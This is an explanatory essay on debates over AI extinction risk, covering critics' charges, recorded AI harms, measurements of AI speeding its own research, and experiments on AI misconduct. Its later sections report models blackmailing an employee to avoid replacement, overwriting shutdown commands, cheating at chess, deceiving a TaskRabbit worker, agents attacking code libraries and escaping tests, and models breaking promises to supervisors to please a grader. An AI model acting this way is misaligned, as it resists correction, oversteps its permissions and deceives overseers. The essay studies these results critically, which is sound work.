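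Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asks why journalists treated Coxon, a junior researcher, as an authority on the end of humanity. The question is fair, because knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an expert on extinction. But Ball also mentions Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and who called Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent "not unreasonable". Ball's claim that the AI industry imposed the story on everyone else is harder to defend, because Good and Bostrom had set out the story's main ideas before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

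### Harms that have already happened

These critics can point to many harms that don't require a superintelligence. AI contributed much more to some of these harms than to others.

In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented the claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the analyst trusted it. Military planes had already taken off to support an armed boarding when officials looked into the report and called off the operation. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), which takes the story from CNN, adds that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear.

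The same article describes an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had reportedly fed intelligence into Maven, a Palantir targeting tool that cut hours of work to a few minutes. They assumed Maven would flag any errors, but it did not. The error seems to have already been in the intelligence, so AI probably contributed by replacing slower checks. That is a serious contribution, but the slower checks might also have missed the error.

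Cyberattacks provide clearer evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though the model sometimes fabricated passwords. By the following summer, AI agents were attacking targets without a criminal directing them. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a widely used library of code. Outside researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

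AI also helps fraudsters make deepfakes, which are convincing imitations of a real person's voice or face. In June 2025 someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians, apparently without success. A 2024 fraud against the engineering company Arup succeeded. An employee in Hong Kong suspected a trick when he received an email about a secret payment, but he sent about $25 million after joining a video call in which all his colleagues were deepfakes. AI's role is unusually clear in this case because the email alone had not convinced him.

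Surveillance on a large scale would often be impossible without AI. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and used the results to help make 962 arrests. The system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them black. That error rate is very low, but accuracy will not reassure a critic who objects to police scanning everyone on a street. O'Sullivan is equally concerned about employers, and mentions Amazon, where software dictates warehouse workers' movements.

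The evidence about self-harm is harder to interpret. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Stuart Russell has cited other transcripts in which a child was clearly suicidal and a chatbot offered to keep the child company instead of recommending a therapist. Even transcripts of a chatbot behaving terribly cannot prove that someone would have lived without it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning. That estimate indicates how many vulnerable people talk to ChatGPT, but not how many of them it harmed or helped.

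Discrimination is also hard to prove, because companies rarely reveal how their software reaches a decision. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants aged 40 and over bring a collective case against Workday, alleging that its screening software rejected them because of their age. Workday denies this, and the judge did not rule on whether the allegation was true. Gebru says such bias could arise because models learn from the internet, where the views of Western men are overrepresented. This is plausible, but it does not show why any particular applicant was rejected.

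The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI is the main reason for the growth, although data centers also handle email, video and other online services. Local effects can be much worse than the global average. O'Sullivan points to Boxtown, a largely black neighborhood of Memphis, where he says Musk's AI company emits 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru says that AI data centers are not really necessary.

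### Doom as advertising

If AI is already doing this much damage, it seems odd that its makers would rather discuss human extinction. Seymour explains this as "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors.

Anthropic's stock market launch on 19 November 2026 fits this explanation. It raised more than $81 billion, a record for such a launch, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). Some of Anthropic's own staff had spent September warning that AI could kill everyone, so such warnings evidently do not deter all investors. But they may not attract investors either. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world, which is reason enough to buy its shares. Lennard also notes that AI stocks fell in the days around the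 September warnings.

A company can raise money more easily by saying its product is extraordinarily powerful, but saying it cannot control that product invites lawsuits and regulation. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. If the accusation is accurate, Anthropic benefits from claims about its technology's power, even though warnings about control are bad for business.

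### The only safe hands

Critics also say that companies use the danger to justify building the technology themselves, arguing that someone will build it, so it had better be someone responsible. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the reason given for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Former OpenAI executives then founded Anthropic and presented it as the safer company. O'Sullivan describes the result as a race in which "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness".

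Good evidence supports this charge, and some of it comes from people who fear extinction. Coxon described his colleagues' justifications for their work in much the same way. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that investors' interests override concern for humanity when the two conflict. The Center for AI Safety adds that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if necessary. Amodei's plan to slow down by agreement is a partial answer, since no company would have to fall behind alone.

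However, this charge could be true even if the danger is real. If superintelligence would kill everyone, no company's promise to build it responsibly is good enough, as Yudkowsky and Soares have long argued.

### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says this is what is "actually happening" behind the talk of extinction. She accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws.

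Other critics suspect the companies of wanting strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Altman gave them some reason to think so in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. But two years later he told senators that requiring approval before a model's release would be disastrous. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Companies that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would not oppose them, so the record since 2025 supports Gebru's version better. One would also expect almost any large industry to oppose strict rules, including industries that never mention extinction.

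A rule can help big companies even if everyone who proposed it was sincere. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly. Such limits make sense to someone who fears a rogue AI, but they could also make AI systems less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent.

### The evidence of sincerity

The best evidence against a purely cynical explanation is that people have given up good jobs. Coxon left Anthropic two months before its shares went on sale. He wrote that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". Within days, a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind announced they were leaving for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Seymour and Marcus, who both dislike this kind of talk, accept that the insiders mean it.

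Sincerity does not fully answer the charge, because sincere people can still serve a company's interests. O'Sullivan argues that safety teams give companies moral cover for building AI quickly, and that ordinary regulation looks trivial beside their papers about preventing extinction.

In November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about, weakening its safety pledges and using its reputation for safety to attract investors. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories include Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone; Pinker, who finds most such scenarios preposterous;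 Torres; Marcus; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

The signatories have plainly not agreed about extinction. Their statement does not mention it and says only that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". But the statement makes it hard to maintain one version of the political critique, that warnings about AI simply serve the companies, because the people best known for issuing those warnings tried to embarrass Anthropic just before the biggest share sale in history. The statement also endorses the critics' complaint that a company can use safety as a brand.

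People on the left can also hold both concerns. Futrelle, writing in The Nation, thinks the summer's hacks are a reason both to fear AI and to regulate the companies aggressively. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that private companies should not have so much power over the future whether or not AI is likely to cause extinction.

### Why motive does not settle the question

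A selfish motive is a reason to give someone's claim less weight, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, for example, but fire is still a real danger.

Suppose someone has studied the other evidence and puts the chance that AI is extremely dangerous at 10 percent. An AI company then warns that it is. If the company would be just as likely to give this warning whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. If the company is twice as likely to give the warning when it is true, the estimate should rise to about 18 percent. The estimate should fall only if the company is more likely to give the warning when it is false, and the critics have not shown that.

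The motives of AI insiders matter most to people who believe in the danger because those insiders do, and much less to anyone persuaded by an argument such as MIRI's, which does not rely on the word of AI companies. Critics have interests too. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, as do Yudkowsky and Soares on the other side, but this does not make any of them wrong.

### What doom talk does

Even a sincere or true warning can do harm. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He writes that investors put in billions more every time someone says AI will kill everyone. He adds that people who fear extinction have raised perhaps a billion dollars without producing a working solution to the core problem, and he doubts that they have thought seriously about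 how a war between people and machines would go.

Marcus's best example is OpenAI, which was founded partly because of fear of what Google might do with AI. But he does not estimate how much money the companies would have raised without the warnings. Once ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, investors hardly needed the warnings to persuade them. The warnings also have effects that Marcus might welcome. Futrelle reports that Coxon's posts set off new demands for regulation in Washington.

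In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport does not think that OpenAI or Anthropic can create superintelligence, but he worries about how believing in it affects the people building AI. He argues that people who think the fate of humanity depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way, and he blames this attitude for the attack on Hugging Face. In his account, OpenAI took an ordinary kind of AI agent, gave it dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many copies into a poorly secured environment, all to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the highway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

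Newport admits that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score to impress investors before selling shares. If so, greed alone might have caused the same accident. One of his readers objected that models from other companies, including Meta, had also escaped from tests, so the problem could not be peculiar to OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection is weaker than it seems, because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is also pursuing superintelligence, though he does not predict doom. But Meta's case suggests that the race to build superintelligence is more to blame than the fear of it, since someone who was afraid of it and not racing to build it would have every reason to be careful.

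Newport wants outsiders to intervene because he no longer expects the companies to behave reasonably on their own. He wants the companies to focus on useful products and follow common-sense safety rules in their research, and he thinks AI could then keep improving without regular scares. Most people who expect extinction would welcome those rules but say they are not nearly enough.

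## Whether AI could improve itself into overwhelming power

Newport treats superintelligence as a fairy tale because he thinks nobody is close to building it. Many people at the AI companies disagree, mainly because they expect AI to do much of the remaining work. I. J. Good could only imagine such a process in 1965, but in 2026 companies and outside evaluators began to measure how much AI was speeding up its own development.

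### How the loop works

Recursive self-improvement usually means that AI agents help develop their successors, rather than that a program rewrites itself while it runs. The agents propose a change to the way models learn, write the code, test it on a small model and study the results. If the change works, the company uses it to train the next model, which is then better at proposing changes. People still choose most of the research directions, so the process depends partly on them.

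A better model gets more research done in a day, but the research also gets harder because researchers find the easy improvements first. If the gain in speed outweighs the added difficulty, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. If the added difficulty is greater, progress slows even as AI does more of the work.

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 6 months, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second takes 4.8 months, the third 3.84, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total time never exceeds

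6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months.

Now suppose each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last. Ten doublings then take

6 × (1.25^10 − 1) / (1.25 − 1) ≈ 200 months.

| Time for each doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the last | 24 days | 27 months | Just under 30 months |
| Same as the last | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.25 times the last | 45 months | 200 months | About 171 years |

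Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand, but capability has no agreed unit, so "doubling" is vaguer than it sounds, which is part of what critics complain about. Researchers often use "effective compute" instead, meaning the computing power that older methods would have needed to produce the same model.

No real process could continue as the first row suggests. The twentieth doubling would take less than three days, while companies need weeks or months to train a large model. Training time, chips or electricity would eventually set a limit. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect that limit after three doublings, which might produce an excellent research assistant, rather than after fifteen, which might produce something nobody could compete with.

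### Reasons to expect slowing

Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with many inputs can speed up only until the scarcest input limits it, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

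In one of the best-known examples of ideas getting harder to find, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 15 percent more researchers than the last. That increase would be a serious obstacle for a slowly growing human workforce, but a small one if each doubling also doubled the research workforce, as it might if the researchers were AI systems. However, a chip with twice as many transistors does not make an AI system twice as good at research, so the example supports Thorstad only to the extent that technical gains turn into research ability slowly.

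El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, found no lasting AI self-improvement from 2023 to 2025. Attempts produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then leveled off, and human researchers came up with every major new design. He also found that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

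Much of that decline comes from the test. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 percent without cheating. GPT-4.1 had already reached 90.2 percent in 2025. El Louadi's claim about who had the ideas was stronger evidence when he made it, but newer models have since overtaken the ones he described.

### Reasons to expect acceleration

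Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, has made the opposite case in the most detail. Its researchers study a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development through better algorithms alone, without extra chips. Factories and power stations take years to build, so AI could improve much faster if it didn't need new ones.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson focus on a number they call *r*. It is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast, each doubling takes

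2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. When *r* is 1, the pace never changes. An *r* of about 1.5 gives the 0.8 in the example above, and an *r* of about 0.75 gives the 1.25. Eth and Davidson think *r* is probably above 1 but are far from certain.

Even an *r* above 1 might not lead to anything like the first row of the table, because *r* would probably fall as algorithms approached their limits. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. The smaller speedup would still be alarming for anyone who relies on having time to correct mistakes.

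How quickly AI could improve itself depends heavily on whether thinking can replace experiments. An idea for training a model may look excellent on paper but fail when tested, and testing it takes computing power. If every experiment were necessary, researchers who thought a thousand times faster would spend most of their time waiting for results. But better researchers may need fewer and smaller experiments, as MIRI expects, and they make fewer coding mistakes. Estimates of *r* from past progress cannot fully separate the effect of more researchers from that of more computing power, because the two have usually increased together.

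### Longer tasks

In its best-known measurement, METR gives AI agents tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to Williams, the longest time horizon for certain software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024.

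Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, underestimated this trend. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and she guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours by early March. But METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly, and the 95 percent confidence interval for this estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

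A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that AI progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed much of the recent speed of progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from a score. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for this training, which they cannot do indefinitely.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a November update in which METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some of them required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the self-improvement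 loop because much of a senior researcher's work is choosing what to study and recognizing whether a result means anything. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming.

### The pace at Anthropic

For a more direct measurement, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

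Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the public part of the evidence, an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

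Progress was already fast during the comparison period. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its similar index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies began to develop reasoning models. That earlier acceleration also shows that a new training method can speed up progress without any self-improvement. METR believes non-AI factors probably helped start the later acceleration too.

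Some readers questioned whether Anthropic had moved to a faster trend at all, since one unusually good model can raise the average slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and thought the data fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which is still an acceleration, but a smaller one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for a jump alone is plausible for public models, but fails once unreleased ones are included.

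A bigger weakness is that outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were at least not confirming what they already believed.

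Anthropic was more cautious in its own public report in August, saying that AI had not yet accelerated its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

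### Figures from the other companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share finished without help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

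Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so they are not independent evidence.

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that its internal index of capability had risen steadily, with no significant acceleration. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually high score for its new Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and greater investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

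### How the measurements fit together

These figures measure different things at different companies. METR's time horizon measures success on prepared tasks with clear goals, while OpenAI's figure covers whatever work its researchers give the AI, including jobs that depend on years of unwritten knowledge about the company's systems. Naam (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence at a stricter standard, 80 percent success, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Extrapolating from METR's tasks gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. By his figures, OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9 minutes.

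Naam's comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated for the best models available, not measured on the ones these companies used. When he matched the models, the extrapolated horizons were still 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, one would expect a large gap if benchmarks favor work that is easy to specify and check. The gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour time horizon can replace an employee for 12 hours.

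AI could also contribute a great deal to Google's progress without speeding it up. If research were getting steadily harder, a lab might need more help from AI each year just to maintain its old pace. Kavukcuoglu's remark would then be compatible with the October report. He may also have been describing gains that came later, or using "recursive self-improvement" to mean any use of AI in building AI. Another possibility is that Anthropic has found a better way to use its models than Google has.

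The evidence is consistent with a self-improvement loop that has started but still depends on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". El Louadi's statement that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement needs revising, but nobody has yet observed fully autonomous self-improvement.

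### What doubling the pace implies

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must be contributing three, which means they are improving three times as fast as before.

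Better methods require both labor and experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling that rate without more experiments takes nine times as much labor. Cotra first estimates a range of about four to nine times as much labor, because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI. She then raises her estimate to about ten because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. That would make a researcher at Anthropic ten times as fast at everything, which is better than adding nine colleagues because their work would have to be coordinated.

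Anthropic's staff have informally estimated the improvement at about twelve times. But people are poor judges of this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and previous research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, started from the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him.

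Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her model also gives a reason for doubt. If experiments do not become more plentiful, going from twice the old pace to four times would require methods to contribute seven units instead of three. The labor needed grows with the square of that contribution, so it would have to rise from 9 times its old level to 49 times, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. AI might manage this, because a model good enough to replace researchers entirely could bring a very large increase at once.

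*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Another year of acceleration is therefore worth preparing for, but the public evidence is too limited to call it the most likely outcome.

### From ability to power

A superintelligence might still lack the means to control anything. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions decide how much power to give it. Hanania has argued at length that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns.

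In weather forecasting, for example, no amount of thinking would make up for missing measurements, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors double every two days, halving the initial error gains only two more days of useful prediction, and cutting it to a thousandth gains about 20 days. If politics, war and markets are similar, a superintelligence would plan better than people but would still often be surprised.

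However, power depends on being better than rivals, and a small advantage can be enough. An attacker only slightly more skilled than a bank's defenders can rob it by finding a flaw in its software before they do. Diminishing returns would protect people only if they set in before AI gained a decisive lead in the activities that matter for control.

Self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose two companies follow the same path, three months apart. In the accelerating example above, the leader is only about half a doubling ahead when it finishes its first doubling. When it finishes its tenth, it is nearly three doublings ahead, so its AI is almost eight times as capable as its rival's. In the slowing example, the same three months give the leader an advantage of about 4 percent after ten doublings. A single winner is therefore a reasonable worry if progress accelerates,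 but if it slows, many systems of similar strength would probably keep each other in check.

Even an AI with a decisive lead in ability would depend on physical production and testing. New chips require factories, and new materials must be tested. To get its own supply of either, the AI would need people's help or would have to wait for enough robots. This is a strong objection to stories in which a superintelligence takes control of everything within a day of appearing. The objection is weaker over several years, especially if companies are giving the AI laboratories, factories and money in the meantime because it runs them well.

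The strongest reply to doubts about intelligence relies on many copies of a model working at once, rather than on a single brilliant mind. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies do not sleep, and one that learns a useful method can pass it to all the others almost at once. OpenAI was already getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day its researchers worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

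"AI 2027" imagines 200,000 copies of a model that together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. It assumes this workforce would speed up algorithmic progress only about fourfold, because of bottlenecks and the models' poorer judgment about what to research. The same workforce might also run thousands of businesses or cyberattacks at once, which need less central direction than a research program. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 200,000 of them may amount to fewer than 200,000 independent minds. But people would have to find a shared weakness before they could exploit it.

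### Whether anyone knows how to build it

Newport makes a more basic objection, that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. He says larger language models would not be nearly enough. In his view, the companies avoid this difficulty by claiming that their models will work out the missing steps, which lets them discuss science fiction "without actually engaging with relevant technical details".

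Newport wrote this in September, and results in mathematics have since made it less convincing. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been unproven since 1859. An OpenAI model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody at either company knew beforehand how to prove these results. Engineers train a model until it can find solutions they could not have described, so the lack of a blueprint for superintelligence is not much of an obstacle in itself.

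Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check every step of a proof without slow trials or the need to persuade people. A system could be far better than any person at proving theorems and still be unable to run a company for a year. Newport may therefore be right that important innovations are missing, particularly for tasks where success is slow or hard to judge. His confidence that they are far away has less support. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025.

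Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but he doubts that self-improvement will be as fast, superintelligence as powerful or the resulting changes as sudden as predicted. One of his reasons, which resembles Thorstad's, is that this would be the largest and fastest transformation in history, and most predictions of that kind fail. He considers none of his reasons decisive and thinks governments should give considerable weight to the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

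In his view, even the best sceptical arguments don't cast doubt on the direction of progress. Someone persuaded by all of them might expect a thousandfold improvement in AI to take 17 years, as in the slowing example, instead of 27 months. People would then have much more time to learn how to control such systems, but they would still need to do so.

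## Whether AI systems act against the people who run them

Slower progress would give people more time to learn to control AI, but they would need that control less if capable systems never worked against their operators. According to the extinction argument, such systems will, because an agent with almost any goal has some use for survival and resources. Researchers have looked for this behavior in experiments, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests. There is now plenty of evidence of misconduct, but it is much less clear that any of the models were seeking power.

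### Blackmail and shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic tested models as assistants at an invented company. A model had an objective and access to the company's email, which showed that an employee who might stand in its way was having an affair. In the best-known case, the company was about to replace the model, and the model blackmailed the employee to prevent the replacement.

In another experiment, researchers gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that a machine will not try to survive unless someone builds that drive into it. But the models still had problems to solve, so they may have resisted only to finish the task. It would be more worrying if a model resisted shutdown after it had finished.

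In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed these and similar experiments. They found the evidence too weak to show whether current systems "scheme", meaning covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals.

### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a phrase she had invented. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, but when he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. One "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after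 Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who study scheming make the same mistakes. These researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models in language that their results do not justify. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and operated the website because the model could not.

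The critics' complaint about controls is clearest in a study of cheating at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of its games, and the critics accept that this was cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they may just have been bad moves.

They also argue that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If a prompt told a model to recommend one dessert but mentioned that another was better, nobody would be alarmed to see the model waver between them. Yet many shutdown experiments have the same structure, because they give the model two conflicting instructions.

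The blackmail test has a related weakness. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The test therefore shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but it provides very little evidence about how often one would do so in an ordinary office. Small choices in the design of such tests can matter a great deal, as Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *The Singapore Consensus*, a survey of research priorities in AI safety.

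Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison is a good reason not to infer lasting desires from a single performance, but it is less reassuring about safety, because an agent with access to real email could do damage while playing a part. The researchers say the risk is worth taking seriously, and that this is why they want better experiments.

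### Pleasing the grader

The best reply to this critique so far is an experiment that avoids most of the faults the critique describes. Reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader often scores the model, might produce a model that does what its developers intend or one that does whatever the grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

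In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI testing group Apollo Research found a way to tell them apart. They used a language model to write thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers, then trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents never described how an AI system behaves, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

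Both copies then received a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could not finish the task without breaking the promise. The team ran this test on versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run without safety training.

| What the model had learned | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
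| The grader rewards finishing, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

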